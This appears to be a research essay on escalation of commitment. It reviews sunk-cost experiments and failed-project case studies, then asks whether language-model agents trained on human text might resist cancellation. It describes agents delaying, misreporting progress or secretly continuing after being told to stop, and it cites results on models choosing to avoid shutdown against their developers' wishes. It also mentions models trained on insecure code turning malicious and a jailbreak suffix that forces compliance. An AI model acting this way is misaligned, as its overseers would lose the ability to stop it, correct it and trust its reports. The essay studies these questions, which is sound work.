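With a 30 per cent chance of success, the person who has lost 80 continues and the person with no losses refuses. This is a sunk-cost effect, but only the person with no losses departs from the risk-neutral rule. The person who has lost 80 takes a bet that is bad on average only when the chance of success is between 18 and 20 per cent. In this example, past losses mostly offset excessive caution.

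The table also doesn't support the idea that commitment keeps growing with investment. The threshold is lowest at a loss of 80, where success would just recover the money, and then rises slowly back towards 0.20. When the loss is already very large, both the extra 20 units and the chance of getting 100 back matter little.

The calculation assumes that the person still feels the earlier loss. If they have come to terms with it, their reference point moves to where they are now, and the threshold returns to 0.40. The calculation also uses probabilities unadjusted, whereas in the full theory people can give special weight to certain outcomes. Arkes and Blumer think this matters for the aircraft question, because abandoning the plane makes the loss certain and finishing it leaves some hope. This special weight would help explain why people continue with projects that have a much lower chance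 of success than the 18 per cent in the example.

### The size of the effect

Roth and colleagues pooled 100 experimental results from research published between 1976 and 2013. On average, people with higher sunk costs were more willing to continue, by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with higher sunk costs would be more willing to continue than a random person from the other group about 64 per cent of the time. This would be 50 per cent if sunk costs had no effect.

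Some of those results are about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. The 62 results about whether to keep funding a project are more relevant to escalation and give d = 0.44. An earlier review of 20 experiments, *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, also found a large effect. For comparison, Feldman and Wong got an average difference of 0.37 just by changing whether continuing or stopping counted as taking action.

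The results vary widely around the average. Roth and colleagues report a measure of spread of 1,337 across the 100 results, when it would be about 99 if all the studies shared a single effect. Most of the experiments used hypothetical stories, often with students. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the project studies may also mix sunk costs with other causes of escalation. But studies that didn't control for such causes found slightly smaller effects, if anything, and we'd expect larger ones if nearness to completion had inflated the average.

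Time seems to affect the two kinds of decision differently. The sunk-cost effect on using things already paid for weakens with time since the payment. This fits the theatre study, where the difference disappeared in the second half of the season. The effect on project funding was stronger after long delays, possibly because projects absorb more effort, and often get closer to completion, as time passes.

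Knowing some economics does little to reduce the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer found that economics students who had studied sunk costs that term answered the ski question much like other students. The ski question is a poor test, for the reason given above, but Roth and colleagues also found no reliable reduction among people familiar with economic decisions.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a broader meta-analysis of the many proposed causes of escalation, including sunk costs. Gwern takes its findings as evidence that escalation has several causes, some more reasonable than others. These include protecting one's image, a conflict of interest between a manager and the company, and a lack of information or alternatives. If that is right, sunk costs, with an effect of 0.44, are only part of the reason real projects continue.

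Some experiments have found no sunk-cost effect. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices and measured how much each household used. They found no evidence that people who had paid more used more of it. Roth and colleagues point out that households could store the product, so they were under less pressure to use it before it went to waste.

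Friedman and colleagues (2007) built a computer game in which players sailed between islands and dug for treasure, both of which used up a limited budget. The amount players had spent on reaching an island made no difference to whether they kept digging or moved on. The game is closer to a failing project than a bottle of water purifier is, because every further dig cost money.

The largest recent test, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski's *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (2025), found only a small effect. In a preregistered experiment with 1,806 participants, they randomly set the price of a ticket to an online task that took about 14 minutes. Raising the price by $2 increased the time people spent on the task by 1.1 minutes, or 0.09 standard deviations. That is roughly a fifth of the average effect in Roth and colleagues' meta-analysis, though this experiment tested decisions about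 using something already paid for.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 11,328 YouTube videos, in which viewers had to wait 0, 5 or 10 seconds before they could skip an advertisement. If the wait acted as a sunk cost, viewers who waited longer should have watched more of the video. Waiting had no significant overall effect on engagement, largely because more people left before the video began. The share who left was 5.2 percentage points higher with a 10-second wait than with none. Outside the laboratory, demanding more of people at the start can make them leave before they feel committed.

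Effort is the kind of investment most like an agent's accumulated work, and the evidence on it used to be weak. An early study found that people stuck with a product after putting more thought into choosing it, but several attempts to repeat this finding failed. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) instead studied decisions about continuing a project. Participants saw a project's chance of success (40, 50 or 60 per cent) and how hard the next arithmetic problem would be, then chose whether to solve it. Some projects ended after that problem. Others needed a second, and participants could abandon these but would lose any reward. Getting an answer right had no effect on whether a project succeeded.

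In a laboratory experiment with 36 people, participants were much more willing to take on a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. According to the fitted model, a typical participant facing a 50 per cent chance of success accepted a first problem about 75 per cent of the time and a second about 93 per cent of the time. In an online repeat with 89 people, the figures were about 62 and 93 per cent.

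However, participants' prospects weren't quite the same at the two decisions. At the first, they didn't know whether the project would require a second problem, while at the second they were one problem away from the end. Some of the extra willingness could therefore be a sensible response to having less left to do.

Comparing people who had solved a hard first problem with those who had solved an easy one avoids this, since both groups were at the same stage. In this comparison, the amount of past effort made no overall difference, and greater effort increased willingness to continue only when the next problem was also hard. Bogdanov and colleagues see this as a sunk-cost effect, but acknowledge that participants might have felt more confident about a hard problem after solving one. Hard problems also took slightly longer, so time may have played some part. The experiment gives good evidence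 that people continue after making an effort, but weaker evidence for the first premise, that they are more likely to continue after a greater effort.

### When it makes sense to consider past costs

Past spending can be evidence about what further spending will bring. Suppose you pay 1 unit to open each of ten boxes, one of which holds a prize. The first box has a 10 per cent chance of holding it. If you open nine and find nothing, the prize must be in the tenth, so you should be much more willing to pay to open it than you were to open the first.

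Now suppose that each unit buys one try on a machine. A working machine pays out 10 per cent of the time, but half of these machines are broken and never pay out. Your first try has a 5 per cent chance of winning. After nine losses, your machine is more likely to be broken, so the chance falls to about 2.8 per cent. Nine failures are therefore a reason to stop, although they were a reason to continue with the boxes.

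Gwern quotes McAfee and colleagues (2007), who argue that past investment is irrelevant to a rational firm only if the chance of success at the next step never changes. They add that a project with very uncertain returns can be worth keeping open because it might still turn out very well. Garland and colleagues (1990) found that people familiar with oil exploration did not show a sunk-cost effect. That makes sense if they treated each dry well as both a cost and evidence about whether there was any oil.

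The studies differ a good deal in how far they rule out such reasoning as a defence. It could justify many of the answers to the aircraft question, because a company that has nearly built a plane knows more about it than one that has only received a suggestion to build it, but it can't justify paying attention to a price that an experimenter picked at random.

| Comparison | Could past spending be useful information? | Could nearness to completion explain the result? | Finding |
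|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft question | Yes | Yes | 85 against 17 per cent would invest |
| Ski trips | Yes, as a sign of quality | No | About half chose the dearer trip, whether or not they had paid |
| TV dinners | No | No | 24 per cent chose the dearer of two identical meals |
| Theatre tickets | No | No | Difference in the first half of the season only |
| Company acquisitions | Probably not | No | Buyers that paid more kept the business more often |
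| Hard or easy first problem | Perhaps, about one's own ability | No | Difference only before another hard problem |
| Ticket to an online task | No | No | 0.09 standard deviations |

The comparisons that best isolate past spending still tend to find an effect, but it is smaller or less consistent than the answers to the aircraft question suggest. I put more weight on these comparisons than on the meta-analysis's average, because the first premise is about past spending when the prospects are fixed.

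A second defence is that a manager may continue a project to protect their own reputation, even when the company would do better to stop. Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers' Project Evaluation Decisions*, found experimental support for the idea that managers persist out of self-interest when they have private information and an incentive to shirk. Reputation does little to explain the TV dinner example, because the choice of which dinner to eat can be kept private.

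People might also be better off with a general habit of finishing things, even if it sometimes leads them astray. Gwern imagines a program that is too optimistic about new projects and always switches to whichever looks best. It would never commit the sunk-cost fallacy, but it would hardly ever finish anything. Felix Hoeffler argued in 2008 that humans may persist, giving up some immediate gains, because they learn faster from seeing a choice through. An experiment with a single decision can't test this defence properly, because the benefits would come over many decisions.

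Arkes and Blumer think sunk costs affect people's decisions because people don't want to appear wasteful. In another of their questions, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a much better press for $10,000. In both versions, it would work 50 per cent faster than the owner's current press at about half the cost. Of the students told they had bought trucks, 49 of 64 accepted the offer, compared with 43 of 81 told they had bought a press. Some of those who refused explained that they already had a good, new press that had cost a lot of money. Avoiding waste is usually sensible, but here it led them to turn down a cheaper way of printing.

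## Persisting with a project and resisting its cancellation by someone else

In nearly all of these experiments, the participants themselves decided whether to continue. The argument about AI agents needs different evidence for its second premise, that the same forces make people resist being stopped by someone else. Most of that evidence comes from case studies and surveys, because laboratory studies rarely include an order to stop.

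One reason for doubt is that resisting cancellation is harder than persisting. To persist, a manager only has to approve another year of funding, but to resist they have to hide figures, stall or recruit allies against the board, and they may lose their job for it. A motive strong enough to make a manager persist may therefore be too weak to make them resist.

Some motives for persisting with a project may not lead people to resist its cancellation by someone else. People who hate waste will dislike a cancellation whoever orders it. But a manager who wants to look like a good judge of products may find it convenient if the board closes the product to save cash, because the manager can go on saying that it would have succeeded. The same manager might fight hard if the board called the product a mistake from the start.

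### Shoreham and Expo 86

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, at an estimated cost of $75 million. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, describe how the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years and the company then abandoned the plant without bringing it into service.

Suffolk County and later New York State wanted to stop LILCO's nuclear plant. To get an operating permit from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the company needed an evacuation plan. South Shore Press' *Cautionary Tale of Long Island's Last Big Power Project*, an opinion piece hostile to LILCO, recounts that the county refused to take part in the plan after the plant's emergency generators broke down. LILCO's chairman replied that the company would run its own plan, and LILCO held an evacuation drill without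 the county. The dispute then reached the state's governor, Mario Cuomo.

The state had more power than the county to stop Shoreham. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, a 1986 law set up a public authority that could buy LILCO's shares or assets, close the plant and dismantle it. Cuomo negotiated a permanent shutdown with LILCO in 1989, when the plant had run only at 5 per cent power, as the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* notes. LILCO's shareholders approved the deal, according to the Long Island Press.

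LILCO fought its opponents, but it is less clear that it resisted cancellation in the sense used here. The county could refuse to cooperate, but the permit was a federal decision. LILCO was working around an opponent when it wrote its own evacuation plan, rather than disobeying someone entitled to order a stop. Once the state had the legal means to take over the company, LILCO bargained and then closed the plant.

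The company's motive is also uncertain. It had finished the power station, so it had already paid most of the cost but had yet to benefit from the electricity. As with High Speed Two, a plant may be worth using once it exists, even if starting it was a mistake. Ross and Staw found support for a model in which the causes of escalation change as a project ages, so the company's motive may have changed over time.

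In an earlier study, *Expo 86* (1986), Ross and Staw examined British Columbia's decision to host a world's fair in Vancouver. They report that the projected loss rose from $6 million in 1978 to more than $300 million in 1985, while the provincial government stood by its plans. The fair went ahead, but the government itself could have cancelled it, so this is a case of persistence and provides little evidence about the second premise.

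Even the persistence may have an ordinary explanation. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, point to costs that arise only if a project stops. These costs are part of the project's prospects, and for a fair they could include payments to contractors and exhibitors. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a simulation in which decision-makers make no errors but still produce what looks like escalation.

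Managers can also use contracts to resist cancellation. A manager who expects the board to lose patience next year could sign long contracts now, so that stopping becomes too expensive. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from normal purchasing, because large projects need long contracts anyway.

### Bad news withheld and bad news ignored

Software managers have also withheld bad news from people who could end a project, as the Army Corps of Engineers did with the canal's rising cost. In 1988 a sister company of American Airlines set out to build Confirm, a travel reservation system, with Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent-a-Car as partners. The project had a budget of $55.7 million and had spent $125 million when it collapsed in 1992. The developer's chairman wrote to the partners that some of the people managing it had apparently "deliberately concealed" important technical and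 performance problems.

Researchers call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect, and their superiors' reluctance to listen to it the deaf effect. Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, interviewed 42 information-systems auditors, whose job includes checking on software projects, and asked roughly 30 of them about reporting trouble. Several had kept quiet to protect themselves. One thought that telling a senior executive to kill his favourite project would be "career suicide". Another had already lost a job by speaking up and, with a family and a house to pay for, would not do it again.

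Auditors who did speak up often had no effect. At one company, the chief auditor recommended in report after report that senior managers cancel a system, but they let it continue. At another, the head of information systems assured the executives that there was no problem while the auditor and others on the project were warning of one. In a third case, managers took a persistent auditor out to lunch and said they appreciated the work but no longer needed it.

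Only some of this behaviour is resistance to cancellation. The silent auditors had invested nothing in the projects and kept quiet because they feared the people who had. The executives who ignored warnings were generally free to continue or stop, so they were persisting. The project's own managers resist cancellation if they hide trouble from superiors who might end the project. The interviews don't show whether managers hide more after spending more.

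The reasons people speak up are also uncertain. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated an earlier experiment on withheld bad news. People who saw a project as riskier were not reliably more likely to think that someone ought to report its status, and perceiving wrongdoing did not significantly affect whether people felt responsible for reporting the status.

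### How common escalation is in software projects

Keil, Mann and Rai's *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000) is the largest survey of the subject. They sent questionnaires to 2,231 American auditors in the mid-1990s and got 579 back. They defined escalation as continuing to give a troubled project resources when the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it.

To estimate how often projects escalate, Keil and colleagues used responses from the 361 most experienced auditors in their survey. On average, these auditors estimated that escalation had occurred in 38 per cent of their last five projects, 30 per cent of all the projects in their careers, and 38 per cent of software projects in general. Keil and colleagues conclude that 30 to 40 per cent of projects escalate to some degree. The escalated projects in the survey continued for an average of 21 months after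 the auditor would have ended or changed them.

These figures depend on the auditors' judgement. The estimate would be too high if companies send auditors to projects that are already in trouble, and too low if companies that employ auditors manage projects better than most. The auditors described 23 per cent of the escalated projects as completed and successful, compared with 84 per cent of the others, so some of the managers who carried on may have been right.

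Keil and colleagues then tested which explanations best separated escalated projects from smooth ones. They randomly assigned auditors to describe either a project that had escalated or one that had gone well, and asked both groups how the main decision-maker had behaved. The table gives the odds ratio for each sign, adjusted for project size. An odds ratio of 4 means the odds of escalation were four times as high when the sign was present.

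| Explanation | What the auditor reported about the decision-maker | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Completion effect | Argued that the project had come too far, or was too close to the end, to stop | 21.3 |
| Self-interest | Hid, distorted or prettified bad news for superiors | 7.3 |
| Sunk cost | Gave past investment as a reason to continue | 4.2 |
| Self-interest | Had career reasons not to report bad news | 3.7 |
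| Self-justification to others | Would look bad if the project ended, or was closely identified with it | 3.6 |
| Self-justification to oneself | Had started the project, been deeply involved in it or repeatedly backed it | 1.2 (not significant) |

Keil and colleagues tested their models on projects they had set aside for the purpose, and the model based on the completion effect best distinguished escalated projects from smooth ones. It correctly identified 72 per cent of the escalated projects and 81 per cent of the smooth ones. The model based on sunk costs identified 83 per cent of the escalated projects but only 38 per cent of the smooth ones.

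I doubt the true effect of completion is anywhere near 21. The auditors in the comparison group had to choose a project they had never thought of stopping. Nobody on such a project needs to argue that it is too close to the end to quit, and there is less bad news to hide, so some of the difference comes from how the projects were chosen. Keil and colleagues also counted the attitude that "we have come too far to quit now" as a sign of the completion effect, but it could just as well reflect a sunk-cost effect. They acknowledge that they found the two hard to measure separately.

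The row about bad news is the most relevant to the second premise. In the auditors' opinion, decision-makers on escalated projects were much more likely to have kept bad news from their superiors. The survey doesn't show whether they did so because of what they had already invested, because they feared for their careers, or because they had more to hide.

### How projects come to be stopped

Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, interviewed 42 auditors to find out how troubled projects had been rescued or abandoned. None of the twelve factors they asked about worked every time. In most cases a senior manager, an internal auditor or an outside consultant started the change.

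The baggage system at Denver's new airport shows how difficult it can be to abandon a project, even for the person in charge. In 1992 the city hired BAE Automated Systems to build a $175.6 million computerised system for the whole airport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* describes a test in April 1994, six months after the airport should have opened, where reporters invited by the city saw clothes and other belongings lying in piles under the tracks. Calleam's *Denver International Airport Baggage System Case Study* adds that nobody had told BAE about the invitation. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely and at first insisted on waiting until the system worked.

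Webb changed his mind partly because the delay was costing $1 million a day. An outside consultant also reviewed the project and supported a conventional system of tugs and carts, which made that option respectable. Webb avoided admitting a mistake because city officials blamed BAE and he presented the manual system as a temporary backup. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and close to $2 billion over budget.

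United Airlines tried to block the mayor's plan. It had hired BAE for its own concourse in 1991, before the city did, and had put considerable effort into the system. After negotiations, United kept a scaled-down automated system on that concourse. Its resistance seems to have grown out of this earlier investment, but United also wanted fast baggage handling for its connecting flights, and would have wanted it even if it had spent nothing.

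Bringing in a new manager may help, as the Californian bank records suggest, but it didn't work quickly at the London Stock Exchange. Peter Rawlins became chief executive in 1989 and inherited Taurus, a project to replace paper share transfers with a computer system. He later said he had doubted it from the start. When he raised his concerns, everyone told him Taurus was well managed, and he didn't intervene for three years.

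By late 1992 Taurus was far behind schedule. Rawlins refused a request for more staff and money, then commissioned a review from Andersen Consulting, which found that the design was still unfinished. He expected the board to dismiss this as a loss of nerve, so he also had the project reviewed by a partner at Coopers & Lybrand, the firm already overseeing it, who largely agreed with the first review. Rawlins prepared board members one by one, worked out how the exchange could manage without Taurus, and offered to take the blame himself. In March 1993 the exchange cancelled the project and he resigned. It had spent more than £80 million, and City firms had spent an estimated £400 million on their own preparations.

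Here the chief executive, Rawlins, wanted to stop the project and had to persuade the board above him. He recalled that senior figures were "fighting to find some reason to carry on". His account is good evidence that people were unwilling to give up the project, though he was the one who cancelled it and had his own conduct to defend.

A project can continue for months after an unfavorable review. In January 1997 an independent firm reported that the problems of California's child-support computer system were unlikely ever to be solved. The state's chief information officer cancelled the system that November. By then its estimated final cost was as high as $345 million, while the original contract was for $75.5 million.

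Another remedy is to set the conditions for stopping before work begins. Keil and colleagues recommend this, and it fits Simonson and Staw's finding about minimum targets. Lee, Keil and Kasi (2012), in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal*, cite earlier research suggesting that people are less willing to escalate after a publicly announced limit on resources. A budget alone may not be enough. Taurus had used up its £50 million by October 1991, and the board voted to keep paying. A limit is more likely to work if reaching it stops the funding automatically, so that someone has to make a new case for continuing.

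### Whether investment itself makes people resist

Researchers choose cases like these because the projects went badly. Nobody writes a case study about a manager who accepts a cancellation and finds the team other work within a week. An earlier version of Taurus ended more quietly in March 1989, when the exchange dropped it after the estimated cost had risen from £6 million to £60 million and the clearing banks had objected. The exchange started again with a new design later that year. The case studies show that some people fight cancellation, but we can't tell from them how many accept it.

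People who resist a project's cancellation often have ordinary reasons. They can lose their jobs, and their department can lose its budget. A project that has spent more usually employs more people, so resistance could increase with spending even if nobody cared about the money already spent. The manager may also know something the board doesn't, for instance that the team has just fixed the fault that caused the delays.

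Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, raise this kind of objection to field evidence in general. They re-examined data on professional basketball, emphasising explanations under which the teams could have acted rationally. Gwern goes further in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, arguing that the convincing examples of sunk-cost bias mostly come from organisations and probably have non-psychological causes such as competition.

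To test whether investment itself increases resistance, an experimenter would use the same design for people as for AI agents, varying only the amount of work already done. Cancellation would have to affect everyone's pay and reputation equally, and the reason given for it would have to be unrelated to the project's quality. The experimenter would record who complied at once, who argued and then complied, and who delayed, misreported progress or carried on in secret. The second premise would have direct support if people who had done more work delayed, misreported or secretly continued more often, but not if they only argued more.

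No published experiment seems to have compared persisting with a project and resisting its cancellation by someone else. Fox and Staw's simulation included opposition within the organisation, but the participants still made the final decision. Harrison and Harrell gave people private information and a reputation to protect, both of which would help someone resist cancellation, and then measured whether they chose to continue.

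When a firm closes a whole division for financial reasons, it creates something close to a natural experiment, because it cancels good and bad projects at the same time, some months old and others years old. A researcher could check how long each team took to stop and whether its last progress reports were accurate. Older projects would tend to be nearer completion, so the most useful comparison would be between projects with the same amount of work left, where one had taken much longer than planned to get that far.

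## How a language model could come to persist like a person

The third premise of the argument is that training on human text gives language models dispositions like escalation of commitment. Most explanations of human escalation don't transfer directly, because a model has no salary to protect and no board to answer to. It could still persist with a failing project, for at least four reasons. It might imitate people who defend their projects, or play a character who would defend one. Training that rewards finished tasks might have made it persistent. Or its earlier outputs, which stay in its context, might make similar outputs more likely.

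From outside, each of these looks like an agent carrying on with a bad project, but they differ in when we should expect that behavior and in what a developer would have to change to prevent it.

### Imitating people who defend their projects

Pretraining adjusts a model to give a high probability to whatever comes next in a text. Suppose the text contains many stories about company presidents and unfinished aircraft, and the presidents choose to continue with frequency p. If the model gives "continue" a probability of q, its average penalty is

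−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q equals p. Now suppose the presidents behave like Arkes and Blumer's students, of whom 85 per cent would finish their plane and 17 per cent would start one. The best predictor gives those same probabilities, and so reproduces the students' pattern without having any stake in the plane.

A language model would learn persistence from written accounts, in which people may persist more or less often than they do in life. Founders who refused to give up write memoirs, but few people write about projects that were cancelled quietly, so the text may exaggerate how often people persist and resist cancellation.

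If a language model persists because it imitates people, the pattern should already appear in the pretrained model, and changing the pretraining text should change it. The pattern should also match the details of human escalation, such as greater persistence when the model made the original decision itself.

The training text also describes the psychology experiments, so a model might recognise a sunk-cost question and give the famous answer without any general tendency to persist. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) separated recognition from general tendencies by running classic experiments with and without naming them in the prompt, and with either textbook or invented materials. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several scripted participants give an obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the participants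 when the prompt left the experiment unnamed. When the prompt named it, the model followed them 83 per cent of the time with the textbook materials and 39 per cent with the invented ones. If a model showed a sunk-cost effect only when the prompt named the effect, that would be poor evidence about how an agent treats a real project.

### Playing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. Predicting a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, requires keeping track of what each of them wants. On their account, post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

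They use this account to explain a surprising experimental result. Researchers trained models to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations the models then said they wanted to harm people. A person who secretly adds security holes to someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't suggest malice.

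A project manager's prompt could have a similar influence. A model cast as a proud executive who launched the product against everyone's advice will probably defend it, while a model cast as an auditor will probably list its problems. The model would still be imitating, but it would be imitating one character instead of people in general. If so, changing only the role, with the same money spent and the same prospects, should change how much past spending affects the model's response.

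Bose's experiments suggest that a role can have large and irregular effects. One experiment tested framing, in which people tend to prefer a sure option when a question describes the outcomes as gains and a gamble when it describes them as losses. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option 62 percentage points more often under the gain wording than under the loss wording. After a one-sentence description of the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing, it chose the sure option 32 points more often under the loss wording. The same sentence only slightly weakened a different bias. Bose warns that such a sentence may work as a plain instruction to disagree, so the result doesn't establish that the model was acting out a personality.

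### Learning to finish tasks

A model could also learn to persist without imitating people. In one common form of post-training, developers give a model tasks, check the results automatically and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They don't reinforce an attempt that stops halfway, even when stopping was sensible.

Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of completing a task and that success earns a reward of 1. Continuing is worth 0.05 on average and stopping is worth 0, so training favours continuing. In general, if p is the chance of success, n the number of steps left and c a charge for each step, continuing pays when

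p − nc > 0

If training doesn't penalize extra steps, any chance of success is enough reason for an agent to continue. The company running the agent pays for every step, so it needs a higher chance of success to justify continuing. A developer could remove this difference by penalizing steps in training, or by rewarding an agent that correctly reports a task as hopeless.

This condition doesn't include the work already done. An agent trained this way might be very hard to discourage, but it should be no harder to discourage after a thousand steps than after ten, if the remaining work and the chance of success are the same. The pretrained model should not show this persistence, which should grow as this training proceeds and change little with the role in the prompt.

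Training by reward alone can produce goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues point to programs that started from random settings and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game. They think a language model is more likely to reuse the characters it already has, because that is a simple way to meet the demands of post-training. They expect larger amounts of post-training to leave more room for other mechanisms, but they did not find that their account became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *CogBias* (2026) attributes a group of model biases to the training process and finds no direct human counterpart for them. One is a tendency to let an answer's length affect its rating regardless of quality.

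One of Marks and colleagues' own observations doesn't fit well with a clear division between the model and its character. They wrote the start of a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability exercise and a request to help poison a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. The model chose the outcome leading to the exercise 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. If post-training created a similar preference for finished tasks, giving the model a different role might not remove it.

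### Staying consistent with its own record

The model predicts an agent's next action from text that includes the agent's earlier outputs. If the record contains forty entries in which the agent decides to continue, a forty-first is likely, much as a speech with ten pages of arguments for a policy will probably have more on the eleventh.

Marks and colleagues describe a simple case of this. Some attacks on chatbots use a string of odd characters that makes the reply open with agreement, such as "Sure, here's". The most probable continuation is then a compliant one, even if the model would normally have refused.

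This resembles self-justification, but the agent needs no self-image to defend. It also works in both directions, so a record of promptly dropping two earlier tasks should make the agent readier to drop the next. The number of entries should matter more than the resources they used. Forty small steps should make the agent more likely to continue than a single large one, whereas a person worried about waste would care more about the large one.

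An experimenter could test this by replacing the full record with a short, neutral summary that gives the same spending, progress and prospects. If the model then persists much less, the wording of the full record was probably causing it to persist.

| Route | Present before post-training? | Does the role matter? | Does a neutral summary weaken it? | Does more past work strengthen it, with the same work left? |
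|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Yes | Somewhat | No | Yes |
| Playing a character | Yes, if the prompt sets up the character | A great deal | No | Yes, if the character would care |
| Training to finish | No | Little | No | No |
| Consistency with the record | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes, through the number of entries |

Real agents could combine several of these. For example, an agent trained to finish tasks would often decide to continue, and having those decisions in its record would make it more likely to continue again.

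### Pretraining or post-training

The first column of the table is the easiest to check, because developers of some open models publish a copy from each stage of training. Researchers have used such models to trace other biases.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with example answers. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings and scored the trained models on 32 biases. Models trained on the same collection should have had similar scores if the biases came from the instructions, whereas pretraining as the source would have produced similar scores among models with the same starting point.

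The pretrained model mattered more than the instructions. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are closer to each other than to outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when they grouped by instructions, and 0.014 for random groups. They found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral. A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

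The result only partly supports imitation. One of the biases is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, both pretrained models showed almost none of this bias. After their original instruction training, T5 scored 0.50, in the human direction, and OLMo scored −0.32, in the opposite direction. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the models' instruction data, most T5 versions stayed positive and most OLMo versions stayed negative. Pretraining therefore seems to have set the direction, but learning from human text did not guarantee the human one. The two models also differ in architecture, so their training text may not explain the difference.

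Work on misleading hints at first seems to place the origin after pretraining. These tests add a cue towards a wrong answer, such as a user's guess, to questions the model can answer correctly. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never followed the cues. In OLMo-2, the share of correct answers that became wrong when a cue was added rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent after training on example conversations.

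But Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that most pretrained models do follow such cues in plain text. They traced the behaviour largely to a few internal components already present after pretraining. Training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, activated these components in chat format. Later reinforcement learning, which reinforces high-scoring attempts, strengthened the effect in almost every comparison. A pretrained model that shows no escalation in conversation may therefore still have the tendency, and a developer could bring it out with training data that never mentions a project.

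Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, offer a rough way to guess which stage of training produced a tendency. They asked models to make arbitrary choices, then put the same questions in everyday settings. One version of Olmo 3 always chose the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and still chose it 93 per cent of the time in everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. It chose 42 as a random number 73 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent of the time in everyday settings. Preferences that survived the change of setting affected 9.8 per cent of questions after pretraining and 12.6 per cent at the end of post-training. Preferences that did not survive it went from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent of questions. Arbitrary choices are very different from decisions about a project, but if an agent's persistence survives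 many changes of wording and setting, it more likely came from pretraining.

### Text about machines

Telling a model that it is an AI would help prevent human-like escalation of commitment only if its training text describes machines as indifferent to past effort.

In *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024) told participants about Pax, who had collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy to get and one hard, and could keep only one. Participants predicted which rock Pax would keep if Pax were an adult, a child, a baby, one of three animals or a robot. In the first experiment, the 90 participants expected adults, children and robots to favour the rock that was hard to get, but not babies or animals. They expected this of robots even though they strongly denied that robots feel regret or frustration. Across all the agents, predictions were related about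 equally to whether participants thought the agent could see an action as wasteful and whether they thought it could see one as regrettable, and less closely to whether they thought it could find a situation frustrating.

The finding about robots was inconsistent across experiments. It recurred in a supplementary experiment but not in the second experiment, which had 220 participants. In another experiment, participants thought chickens were more likely than robots to show the bias. The question about rocks also concerns which possession to keep, so people might answer differently about a robot with a failing project.

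Still, the people who write about machines presumably share these expectations. If they imagine a robot that hates to waste its work, they will write stories about such robots, and a model that learns from those stories how an AI behaves could also learn the sunk-cost effect. Calling the agent an AI would then not remove the effect.

Training text about AI influences what models choose when they act as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then posed dilemmas to the models as an "AI assistant". In each dilemma, one option served the assistant's own ends against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose that option.

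| Pretraining text | Dilemmas matching the added documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

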